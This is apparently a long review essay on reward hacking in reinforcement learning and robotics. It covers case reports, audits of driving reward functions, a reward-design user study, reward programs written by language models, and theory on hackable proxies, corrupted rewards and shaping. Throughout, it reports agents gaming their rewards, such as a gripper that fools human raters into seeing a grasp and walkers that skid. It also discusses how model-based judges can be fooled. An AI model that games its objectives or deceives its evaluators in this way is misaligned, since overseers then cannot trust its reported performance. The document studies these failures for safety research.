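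This repair was sensible, but like most repairs to simulated bodies, it came after someone had understood the trick. It also dealt only with depth, so a gripper that pressed an object against a wall could still appear to hold it for a second or two. Asking the robot to lift the object and carry it somewhere would rule out more of these tricks, but would require longer clips.

A second camera would also help, because a gripper that looks lined up with the object from one angle usually won't from another. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* describes a robot hand, Dactyl, that uses three cameras, partly because objects can block each other from view. Dactyl's controller uses the cameras to locate the object. A human judge could use the same arrangement, but would have more to watch.

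### When a model does the judging

Human attention is the scarcest resource in this method. Christiano and colleagues report that raters took three to five seconds on an average comparison, so the 700 comparisons used for their simulated robots took between 35 minutes and an hour. The raters gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did, while the learned predictor scored all of it, including behaviour unlike anything the raters had seen.

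Even if the human raters make no mistakes, the reward predictor may be right about every clip it learned from and wrong about something new. Christiano and colleagues say that collecting comparisons throughout training prevents the agent from exploiting such weaknesses. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing the video game *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies became extremely long.

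In their DeepMind post, Krakovna and colleagues also suggest correcting a faulty reward model with more feedback. That seems right when a person can recognise the new behaviour as bad, but it doesn't work for the gripper, because its raters saw the trick and approved of it.

Christiano and colleagues chose which clips to show people by training several predictors on different random samples of the comparisons and picking the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most. This is close to an anomaly flag, since disagreement suggests that the behaviour is unfamiliar. They call the method a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse on some tasks.

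It would probably have missed the gripper too. All the predictors would have learned from raters who thought they saw a grasp, so they would all have scored the behavior as a grasp.

The researchers also rescaled the predicted rewards to a constant spread, which stops them from growing without limit. Rescaling keeps rewards in the same order, so the false grasp would still have earned the same reward as the real one.

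Newer systems replace the human rater with a vision-language model, a neural network that handles both images and text. The designer writes down the goal, and the model estimates from the robot's camera images how close the robot has come to it. This is attractive for jobs such as folding cloth, where a short list of positions can't describe the state of the object, and it is far cheaper than paying people to watch clips.

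The key measure of such a system is its false success rate, the share of failed attempts that the judge accepts. Even a low rate can cause trouble early in training. Suppose a judge accepts every real grasp and 5% of failures, and a robot succeeds in 10 of its first 1,000 attempts. The judge accepts those 10 and about 50 of the 990 failures, so about five out of six rewarded attempts are failures.

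Those 50 failures mostly add noise if they have nothing in common. But if they share a pose that the robot can repeat, training will reinforce the pose, and the false-success rate will climb as the robot uses it more. A judge that was wrong about 5% of the robot's failures before training might be wrong about nearly all its failures afterward. An accuracy figure from a fixed set of images is therefore weak evidence that the judge is safe to train against. To find out, researchers would have to train a robot on the judge's verdicts and then check its final attempts independently, for example by weighing what the gripper is holding.

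### From the simulator to the machine

A policy trained in simulation has to transfer to a real machine, and whether an exploit still works there depends on what the exploit relies on.

The DeepMind post includes a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. If the slide relied on faulty contact physics, a real copy of the robot presumably wouldn't slide. But a robot that exploits the reward formula by shuffling back and forth on a straight path can collect the same reward in simulation and on real hardware.

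Comparing real and simulated returns is therefore a useful check for the first kind of exploit. If a policy earns 4,000 in simulation and 200 on the machine, something is wrong. The cause may be ordinary, such as a motor that responds more slowly than its model, so somebody still has to investigate. The check would also miss the shuffling robot, which earns the same return in both.

Engineers can also reduce the reward from simulator exploits by varying the simulation. OpenAI trained Dactyl's vision network only on simulated images and used domain randomization, which changes properties of the simulated world at random so that the network can't depend on any one version of it. OpenAI did this to make the network work on a real hand, but randomization should also weaken some exploits.

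Suppose a skid works only within a narrow band of friction, and the simulator draws friction from a range fifty times wider. The skid then works in 2% of episodes. If it earns a reward of 40 when it works and nothing otherwise, its average is 0.8, well below the 10 that a clumsy walk earns every time.

Even when the simulation randomizes friction, a policy that can detect how slippery the floor is might still skid in the 2% of cases where skidding works. More seriously, randomization covers only the properties somebody chose to vary. If the legs can hook together in every version of the simulation, varying the friction may not stop the policy from exploiting that.

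Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator exploits are relevant to the real world, even though it has no simulator bugs, because a simulator bug is only one kind of false assumption. Someone building a system to manage real traffic, for instance, might wrongly assume that the routing software has no security holes.

I think the reply makes a sound point about design, and the radio circuit supports it well. It doesn't show that hardware exploits are common.

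### Why hardware cases are scarce

Of the 12 accounts that Dharna and colleagues class as reward hacking, only the oscillator case occurred in physical equipment. The collection is not a representative sample, and many of its contributors work mainly with games and simulations, but one in twelve is still low enough to need some explanation.

The simplest explanation is that real robots get far fewer tries than simulated ones. A hundred thousand walker episodes of eight seconds each would take one physical robot more than nine days of nonstop running, not counting the time to stand it up after each fall. A thousand simulated copies running at normal speed would finish in about 13 minutes.

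If random exploration finds an exploit once in 10,000 episodes on average, simulated robots that train for a total of 100,000 episodes will find it about ten times. A physical robot that trains for 500 episodes has only about a 5% chance of finding it.

Real robots may also explore less wildly. Smart and Kaelbling (2002), discussing Q-learning for mobile robots, note that the way a robot gathers its training samples does not affect the policy Q-learning produces in the limit. A person can therefore drive the robot through its early runs, which reduces the random exploration where many exploits begin.

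They also argue that a sparse reward, which the robot receives only at a few moments such as reaching a goal, is generally easier to design than a controller. Sparse rewards leave out the intermediate rewards that let the simulated boat and bicycle earn points by going in circles. But they don't help if the check for success is wrong.

Safety stops probably explain less than one might expect. Engineers have good reason to install torque limits and an emergency switch, which would end any episode in which a robot threw itself across the laboratory. But neither the Lego robot, which moved gently along a line, nor the oscillator, which sat on a bench, did anything that would trip a safety stop.

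Exploits on real hardware may be under-reported even more than those in simulation, because someone usually stands near a learning robot and can change the reward the same day without writing up the exploit. Teams that train in simulation first will also find many of their exploits there and count them as simulation cases, even though they were training for a real robot.

I suspect the small number of trials matters most, followed by under-reporting. Neither would make an hour of learning on hardware safer than an hour in simulation. Slow learning also offers less protection when robots share their experience. A hundred walkers learning together would get through those 100,000 episodes in a little over two hours.

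## Surveys and audits of how reward functions are written

A few researchers have counted the mistakes in a defined set of reward functions, or those made by a defined group of people who write them. These counts give a rate of faulty rewards, which case reports can't. They don't give a rate of exploits, because an agent may never find the fault in its reward.

### Nineteen papers on self-driving cars

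In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They included every one they could find from a leading robotics or machine learning venue, plus some from respected venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily chose ten for closer study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so they wrote to the researchers behind the papers.

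Knox, Allievi and colleagues then applied eight checks. In the journal version (2023), they also counted the reward functions that left out something important, such as passenger comfort or fuel.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of an outcome? | Yes in 13 of 19 papers |
| Does it rank a crash above staying parked? | Yes in 7 of 9 |
| Does it demand safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's? | No in 9 of 9 |
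| Does it contain a loophole that an agent has learned? | No blatant ones, one subtle one |
| Does it omit an outcome that matters? | Yes in 10 of 10 |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count given |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes for all 8 teams that described their process |
| Does the paper leave out part of the task's definition? | Yes in 9 of 10 |

The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway along its route with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. But the reward that Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2017) used in CARLA, a driving simulator, gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts only 0.00002 times the collision damage, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Knox and colleagues estimate that, on a one-kilometre route, the crash scores 501 points and parking scores 0.

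A safe arrival earns a reward of 1,003, so a car that can drive well gains nothing by crashing, but one that can't still earns more by setting off than by staying put.

### The crash risk built into a reward

The third check asks how often a car can crash before driving scores worse than parking. If p is the chance of a safe trip, the two options score equally when:

return for parking = p × (return for a safe trip) + (1 − p) × (return for a crash)

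Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a car to cross an intersection. Their reward was −0.01 per step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a safe crossing takes four seconds, or 20 steps, so it earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Waiting out the 20-second time limit costs 1 point. A crash halfway across costs 10.1. Solving for p gives:

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

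Driving therefore beats parking as long as the car completes about five safe crossings per crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so this threshold is one collision every 110 metres.

Even the most cautious of the nine rewards allows about one collision per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. The human figures include only collisions reported to the police, which exaggerates the gap somewhat, but probably by far less than a factor of 2,000. One of the nine papers concerned a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by road safety standards.

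To match even the drunk teenager, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of roughly 180,000 instead of 10. A penalty that large conflicts with limiting rewards. If the designers clipped each step's reward to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty would be only 1 point, and driving would earn more reward than parking even if the car crashed on about 95% of its trips. Clipping shrinks intended penalties as well as the huge bonuses that come from simulator glitches.

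Knox and colleagues acknowledge that an unskilled car can learn never to move if the penalty is enormous. They suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually as the car improves.

The audit found many faulty rewards but hardly any exploits. The subtle loophole in the table is from the racing game, where the car earned reward for staying in the middle of the track and so missed the fastest line. Knox and colleagues suspect that they found no blatant loopholes because designers had already noticed them and changed the reward.

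### Thirty people and a very small world

Trial and error is common outside driving too. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function this way.

The researchers then watched 30 people write a reward for Hungry Thirsty, a simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its goal is to be fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

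Each volunteer chose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The obvious correct answer was to give 1 point for every fed step and 0 for every hungry one. All the available algorithms could learn from that reward, but 97% of the volunteers added other incentives.

Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it kept the agent fed for as long as the best policy under the simple reward did. 83% of the rewards passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners, so 53% of the volunteers had misstated the task.

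One volunteer's reward function gave −1 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, 0.3 when it was only hungry, −0.35 when it was only thirsty, and 1 when it was neither. Under this reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart, the greatest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. The agent earns 10 points by eating for about ten steps before it gets thirsty. It then loses 9 points walking nine steps to the water, hungry and thirsty, and earns 2.7 walking nine steps back, hungry but no longer thirsty. The round trip earns 3.7 points in 28 steps, whereas standing at the water earns up to 8.4 in the same time.

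All four of these rewards already lie between −1 and 1, so clipping them to that range would change nothing. An alarm on high returns would probably not go off either, because drinking for a whole episode earns at most 60 points, and a well-fed agent could earn more.

The mistake came from treating the reward as a rating of how good each situation is, which 83% of the volunteers did at some point. Only 30% talked about how rewards add up over time. One of them warned that an agent rewarded for being hungry but not thirsty would collect points at the water instead of looking for food. That volunteer still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for this state, and it failed when the food and water were far apart.

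### Rewards that suit one algorithm

The other common problem was overfitting, where a reward works well with a particular algorithm or setting but does worse than another reward across a wider range of them.

To check for overfitting, Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward each volunteer had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. They called the final reward overfitted if an earlier one clearly beat it with at least one algorithm. This happened to 15 of the 22 volunteers (68%) who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. In one case, training with the discarded reward produced 138,092 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, while training with the submitted one produced 1,031.

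The 68% figure needs some caution because "clearly" meant a difference of 20,000 fed steps, or four extra steps per 200-step episode, which is a fairly low bar. Each final reward also had to hold up with three algorithms, and its designer may not have used any of those versions.

Their computer experiments are more convincing. They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards using Q-learning, a value-based algorithm, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and repeated the training and ranking. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

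The result means that a robot's good behavior in testing, a common source of reassurance, is weak evidence of how it will behave on the same reward after an engineer changes the algorithm or its settings. An overfitted reward isn't the same as an exploit, though, because the agent may just fail to learn.

### Train, watch, patch, retrain

Teams usually repair a reward function by training an agent, watching what it does, patching the reward if the behaviour is wrong, and training again. This works well for exploits like the boat that circled a lagoon, which anyone watching would notice within a minute. It can't fix an exploit that nobody notices, which can happen in several ways.

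The exploit may be rare. If it occurs in 1% of episodes and an engineer watches 50, there is a 60% chance the engineer never sees it. It may also appear late in training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train longer on the final reward than on the versions they tested, which gives the agent extra time to find a new exploit after the checking has stopped.

A test may also omit the conditions that matter. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a robot whose reward depends on a program that recognises types of terrain. When the robot meets lava, which is new to the program, the program produces a meaningless label and the robot receives an arbitrary reward. The robot might then drive into the lava, and testing it only on grass and dirt would not have revealed this risk.

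Knox and colleagues suggest a more precise check than watching alone. The designer takes a recording that contains the bad behaviour, makes a minimally altered version without it, and calculates the return of each. If the version with the bad behaviour scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. This check needs no retraining, but somebody still has to notice the behaviour and recognise it as bad.

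*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, found no comprehensive framework for validating rewards apart from the manual checks by Knox and colleagues. It also considered it impractical to check by hand whether a driving reward encourages unwanted behaviour, so automatic checks would help.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, offer a partial substitute. A person ranks some examples of behaviour, the reward function ranks the same examples by return, and a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree. Without ties, the formula is:

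coefficient = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

In the CARLA example, a person would rank a safe trip first, parking second and a crash last. The reward is higher for crashing than for parking, so the two rankings agree on two pairs of outcomes and disagree on one. This gives a coefficient of one third, where 1 is a perfect match.

In a test with 11 practitioners, again using Hungry Thirsty, access to the coefficient raised by 41% the rate at which they picked rewards that produced good policies. That is encouraging for a tool that takes little effort to use, though the sample is tiny. Like watching, the coefficient can miss exploits that nobody anticipated. If nobody thinks to include a skid among the walker's examples, a reward that favours skidding can still score 1.

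*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), a follow-up, reports that most practitioners still adjust their rewards by trial and error. Better tools don't seem to have replaced this practice yet.

### Rewards written by language models

Some researchers now use a language model to write the reward function. Typically, a person describes the task in words, the model writes the function as a short program, and an algorithm trains a simulated robot on it. The model can then revise the program based on the results. This automates the repair cycle and lets a team try far more rewards than the four or so that an average volunteer tried in an hour.

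Work on this method has continued through 2025 and 2026, including *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025). *Reward-Zero* (2026) reviews earlier work, and the remaining challenges it lists include verification to prevent reward hacking, hidden biases in the rewards, and mismatches between the text and what the robot observes. It also notes that recent proposals emphasise human refinement and formal safety guarantees. *RHyVE* (2026) treats the model's rewards as hypotheses to verify, and proposes using the phase of training to decide when to deploy them.

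The field recognises the risk, but there seems to be no published figure for how often rewards written by language models are exploited, and no standard way to screen them. Researchers can keep whichever reward produces the best score on a separate measure of success. This would remove a reward that teaches a walker to stand still, but not one whose exploit also scores well on that measure, such as turning a Lego block upside down to pass a height test.

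Trying many candidates can make this worse. Suppose 2% of the programs lead to behaviour that fools the success measure and gets a perfect score. A set of 100 candidates then has an 87% chance of including at least one such program, and picking the highest-scoring candidate will tend to select it.

An audit like the one for driving would be fairly easy to run here, because the rewards already exist as code. Researchers could write a few dozen pairs of good and bad behaviours for each task, then automatically count how many of the reward programs score the bad behaviour higher.

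### Academic rewards and industrial robots

None of these studies sampled industrial robotics. The driving audit covers published research, and companies' production rewards may differ considerably. Company engineers can spend months on one task, and they may rely on speed limits, emergency stops and other controls outside the reward. But a warehouse robot can also go wrong in many more ways than an agent on a 4 × 4 grid.

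The volunteers in Booth and colleagues' experiment were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates from four American research universities. Each worked alone for an hour and could earn a $10 bonus. An experienced team would probably make fewer careless mistakes. But the volunteers had a big advantage over most engineers, because the task came with an exact measure of success that they could have copied into the reward.

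Four of the five people who wrote the driving audit worked for Bosch, a major supplier of car parts, so companies employ people who could audit private reward functions in the same way. The companies could publish how many functions failed each check without publishing the functions.

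## Theory: when pursuing a proxy reward damages the intended objective

An audit can find faults in existing rewards, but it does not settle whether a proxy can differ from the intended objective and still be safe to maximise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) showed that this depends on which policies the agent can choose from. If it can choose any policy, essentially no such proxy exists.

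### What makes a proxy hackable

Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the proxy reward, and J\*(π) for its expected return under the intended reward. Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards hackable if the agent has two policies, π and π′, such that:

J(π′) > J(π) and J\*(π′) < J\*(π)

A proxy reward is hackable if the agent can switch from some policy π to another policy π′ that raises the proxy return and lowers the intended one. If the agent has no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable. Ties don't count, so an unhackable proxy can give two policies the same return when their intended returns differ, but it can't rank them in the opposite order.

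Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It either cleans each room or doesn't, so it has eight possible policies. If the owner values each clean room at 1 point but rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. Switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward means cleaning at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, and neglecting the kitchen loses the owner at most 1 point, so the owner's total never falls.

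If the owner rewards only cleaning the attic, the proxy is hackable. Cleaning the attic alone earns 1 point and cleaning the other two rooms earns nothing, but the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

A proxy that ignores differences in importance can also be safe or unsafe, depending on the rooms' true values. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of 1 point per room is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) higher than cleaning the kitchen alone (worth 3).

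### Why almost every proxy is hackable

A learning robot usually acts with some randomness, which is enough to make the safe proxy for the attic and bedroom unsafe. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else. It earns 0.6 from the proxy and is worth 0.6 to the owner. Another policy cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. It earns only 0.5 from the proxy but is worth 1.5 to the owner. The worse policy scores higher on the proxy because it cleans the attic slightly more often, and the proxy gives no reward for cleaning the kitchen.

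Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of available policies contains an "open set", two rewards can be unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one of them is trivial. Equivalent rewards rank all the policies in the same order. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, so the agent learns nothing from it. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes a policy whose action probabilities can all shift slightly, in any direction, without taking the policy out of the set. The set of all policies meets this condition.

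The theorem holds no matter how the environment responds to the agent's actions. But it assumes that the number of states and actions is finite, and that the reward at each step depends only on what happens at that step.

The proof relies on the fact that expected return is linear in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there:

expected return = sum over all states and actions of (reward × expected discounted number of visits)

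For example, suppose a much simplified walker can choose to walk, skid or stand still at each step. The intended reward is 1 for walking and 0 for anything else. The proxy gives 1 for walking, 0.5 for skidding and 0 for standing still. This proxy looks fairly good, since always walking would maximise it.

| Policy | Walking | Skidding | Standing | Proxy reward per step | Intended reward per step |
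|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant walker | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Frequent skidder | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Changing from the hesitant walker to the frequent skidder raises the proxy reward by 0.15 and lowers the intended reward by 0.30.

A small change does the same kind of damage. Suppose the robot shifts 3% of its total time to skidding, taking 1% from walking and 2% from standing. The proxy reward rises by 0.005 per step and the intended reward falls by 0.01. Because both returns are linear, this shift has the same effect from any starting policy that sometimes walks and sometimes stands.

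Each reward sets the ratio at which one behaviour can replace another without changing the total reward. Here, two steps of skidding earn as much as one step of walking under the proxy, but skidding earns nothing under the intended reward. If any ratio differs between two non-trivial rewards, some small change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other, and the open set guarantees that the agent can make that change. If all the ratios match, the two rewards rank the policies either in the same order, which makes them equivalent, or in exactly the opposite order, which makes them hackable.

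Skalse and colleagues show that the problem does not disappear once the agent is good at the task. The theorem still applies if the agent uses only policies whose proxy return is within some fixed margin of the best possible, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

The damage may be small, though. If the simplified walker must earn at least 0.95 per step from the proxy, a hackable pair still exists, but the walker has to walk at least 90% of the time, so its intended reward can't fall below 0.90. If skidding earned 0.99 instead of 0.5, a robot that always skidded would also meet the 0.95 minimum, with an intended reward of 0. The theorem applies equally to both proxies, although the difference between them matters a great deal in practice.

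### Finite sets of policies

Skalse and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for finite sets of policies. If at least two of the policies behave differently, every intended reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it.

The proof gradually changes the intended reward into its negative, along a path that avoids trivial rewards. By the end, every preference between two policies has reversed. Two policies must tie before the preference between them can reverse, and the proof stops at the first tie. The reward at that point ties at least two policies that the intended reward ranked differently, but it hasn't reversed any preferences.

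This explains why the cleaning robot had a safe proxy when it had only eight policies. It is less useful for building a robot, because the construction starts from the intended reward, which designers usually can't write down. A training run also passes through only a finite number of policies, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

### Bounded rewards are hackable too

The theorem already covers bounded rewards. In a world with finitely many states and actions, the expected rewards form a finite list, so they are always bounded. Skalse and colleagues don't discuss reward limits, but it follows that limiting the reward does not avoid their result. For example, the simplified walker's rewards all lie between 0 and 1, and its proxy is still hackable.

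Clipping can change the ranking of policies because it changes some rewards and not others. Dividing every reward by the same large number would also bring rewards within a narrow range, but it would leave the ranking unchanged, so a hackable proxy would stay hackable. The clipped reward is still a proxy, so by the same theorem it is hackable unless it is trivial or equivalent to the intended reward.

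A cap on return depends on the total reward so far, which an ordinary single-step reward can't depend on. If the state includes a running total with finitely many possible values, the theorem also applies to the capped reward.

Many physical robots have continuous joint angles and torques, which fall outside the formal setting. Their expected return is still a weighted sum of visits, so there is little reason to expect them to be safer. Bounding a reward does not by itself make it unhackable, though a limit may reduce the reward from an exploit or make the exploit less likely.

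### Extra rewards that cancel around a loop

The exception for equivalent rewards is useful in reward shaping, which adds small rewards along the way and can speed up learning. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to add these rewards without changing which policies are best.

The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward:

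extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With no discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward is the change in potential. If the agent goes round a loop through states A, B and C, the extra rewards are Φ(B) − Φ(A), Φ(C) − Φ(B) and Φ(A) − Φ(C), which add up to zero. With discounting, the discounted extra rewards over an endless run add up to −Φ(starting state) whatever the agent does, so they don't favor any route.

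Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper with the same title, gives an example without discounting. A bicycle stands in a row of positions leading to a goal worth 100 points, and each step loses 1 point. Adding 3 points for every step towards the goal makes a forward step worth 2, while a backward step still loses 1. Rolling forward and back then earns 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat this forever without reaching the goal. If the positions instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a forward step still earns 2 but a backward step loses 4. Each round trip then loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

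The same method would have removed the incentive for Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle to circle. With a potential equal to minus the distance from the goal, riding away would have lost as much reward as riding back gained. In their own description, quoted by Klassen, the bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20–50 metres. In the DeepMind list it circles the goal instead, but the gains and losses would cancel on either loop.

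The extra reward doesn't change which policy is best. It lowers the best achievable return from each state by Φ(s), whichever action the agent takes first, and subtracting the same number from every option doesn't change which one is highest. Klassen notes that the same shift applies to any policy, so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

Ng, Harada and Russell also prove a converse. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

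Potential-based shaping would probably help with the StarCraft shields too. If the potential rose as the enemy's health and shields fell, agents would lose reward when the shields grew back. But shaping can't correct flaws in the main reward it is added to. An arm whose main reward is for the height of a Lego block's bottom face will still earn that reward by turning the block over. Shaping also wouldn't prevent the number overflow exploit in the aircraft simulator or the gripper's trick of only appearing to hold an object, because the main reward was already high for the wrong behaviour in both cases.

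Potential-based shaping, which adds rewards without changing the optimal policy, is not standard practice in robotics. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a running humanoid, notes that most successful robot learning has used simpler extra rewards without this guarantee. Earlier studies reported that potential-based shaping sped up learning, but mostly on grids or simple systems.

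### When the reward signal may be false

An agent may also be unable to trust the reward it observes. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models a world in which each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. The two may differ because of a broken sensor, a software bug, a mistaken formula or the agent tampering with its own reward.

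Regret measures how much less true reward an agent collects than one that knew the true reward function from the start. An impossibility theorem shows that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

One of their examples is a robot that gets a maximum reward reading in the shower, perhaps because water has short-circuited its sensor. Suppose it can either shower or bake cakes for 100 steps. In one possible world, each step of showering is truly worth 0 and each step of baking is worth 1. In another, the values are reversed, but a different pattern of corruption produces the same readings. The robot can't tell the worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it showers for 70 steps, it earns a true reward of 30 in the first world and 70 in the second. However it divides its time, it earns 50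 or less in at least one world, where it could have earned 100.

The proof pairs every world with a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r. The result is not very surprising, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, because it allows any corruption at all. A second theorem is more troubling because it assumes that only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and many states have high rewards. Even then, an agent that treats its readings only as evidence about the true reward can settle permanently in a corrupt state. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its average regret can be as high as 0.99 per step.

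Both results hold with rewards between 0 and 1, so a reward limit doesn't help. They also apply to an anomaly detector that uses only the agent's observations, without assumptions about how true and false rewards differ, because it would raise the same flags in both of the robot's possible worlds.

The way out is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from somewhere else. In ordinary reinforcement learning it observes the reward of the shower only while standing in the shower, so nothing ever contradicts a false reading. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn all the true rewards if it can check each state in at least one of two ways:

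- from a state that the designers know to be free of corruption, such as a laboratory where a person carefully evaluates what the robot did
- from more than 2q different states, where q is the largest number of states that could be corrupt

With q = 1, three vantage points are enough, because at most one can be wrong and the majority will still be correct. The agent's average regret then falls towards zero over time.

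The majority vote works only if the errors depend on where the agent is when it observes. Extra cameras could therefore expose the gripper's trick, but a wrong formula for a stacked Lego block gives the same wrong answer from everywhere. Everitt and colleagues accordingly present position-dependent error as a natural assumption for sensor faults, and suggest that human misjudgements need different assumptions.

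Without extra information, an agent can still reduce the damage by "quantilising", which means picking at random among states whose readings exceed a threshold instead of always choosing the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and the assumptions about free movement and plentiful rewards hold, the agent's average regret is at most about 0.06. It achieves this by giving up some reward in the good states. Everitt and colleagues also describe a version for more realistic environments, but call it unsuitable for practical use.

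In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assume instead that the true reward changes gradually between neighbouring states, while corrupt readings stand out as spikes. This assumption allows an anomaly detector to work. The designer supplies a measure of distance between states, and the true rewards of two states can never differ by more than that distance. If two neighbouring cells are less than 5 apart and read 11 and 6, at least one reading must be false. The algorithm starts with the state that breaks this rule most and marks states as corrupt until no violations remain.

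They tested it on a five-by-five grid where the goal was worth 10 per step and two other corners showed a reward of 11 but were really worth 6. An ordinary agent went to one of those corners and collected a true reward of 48. The agent with the detector collected 64, as much as an agent that could see the true rewards, but needed about 1.8 times as many episodes to learn.

This is a good result when the assumption holds, but a real robot's reward often jumps. If a robot earns 1 point for a completed grasp and nothing for a near miss, a genuine success also produces a spike in reward. The designer could allow for this by placing success and failure far apart in the distance measure, but would have to know which states were real successes.

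### How far the worst case applies to a real learner

These theorems show that bad outcomes are possible, but an agent may never encounter them in training. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts complicated behaviours that are excellent but earn little proxy reward. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so a proxy that undervalues this outcome does no harm.

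In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tried to measure how often maximising a proxy damages the intended objective. They generated small artificial worlds, including grids up to 14 cells wide and random environments with up to 512 states. In each, they drew a random intended reward and blended it with another random reward to make ten proxies, some close to the original and some far from it. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength and tracked the intended return.

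The intended return peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Nearly all the proxies tested were presumably hackable under the strict definition, so hackability seems to be a poor predictor of harm. But the figure doesn't transfer to robots, because the rewards were random rather than written by people, any drop counted, however small, and the optimiser computed its policies from a full description of the world instead of exploring it.

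Karwowski and colleagues also explain why the intended return falls late in optimisation. They treat the possible visit counts as a solid shape with flat sides and deterministic policies at its corners. Optimisation moves through this shape in the direction that raises the proxy return. At first the intended return nearly always rises too, provided that the two rewards point in broadly similar directions. When the policy reaches a side, it has to move along that side, and the new direction may lower the intended return. They derive a rule for when to stop optimising and prove that it avoids the fall.

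A robot that explores only some of the possible policies may stop learning before it finds one that damages the intended objective. It may also settle on a worse policy than a perfect optimiser would. For example, training can get stuck on skidding even when walking would earn more reward.

Better training can also make a proxy unsafe after it has seemed fine for years. Skalse and colleagues cite a task that was already a widely used benchmark when a simulated cheetah learned to cartwheel so fast that it broke the simulator. This is probably the same cheetah that caused the overflow error by spinning. Skalse and colleagues also describe experiments in which the proxy and intended returns rose together until the intended return suddenly collapsed.

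Some later work replaces the strict definition with a test of whether maximising the proxy makes the agent do worse than a trusted policy on the intended objective. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes this test and calls the earlier standard "clearly too restrictive", and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts it. The test is closer to what an engineer needs to know, but it requires a policy whose behaviour is already acceptable.

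## Theory: what a limit on reward can and cannot guarantee

Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that a bounded reward can still be hackable, but a limit may reduce the gain from an exploit until it is no longer worth learning. Amodei and colleagues suggested such a limit, which they called "reward capping", and thought it might be effective in some cases. They wanted it to stop strategies that rarely work but yield an extreme reward when they do.

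Suppose a robot can earn a return of 50 by working. It can instead try to exploit a software bug that gives a reward of 1,000,000 once in 10,000 attempts and nothing otherwise. Each attempt returns 100 on average, so a robot that maximises its average return will try the exploit. If the designers cap the reward at 1, that average falls to 0.0001.

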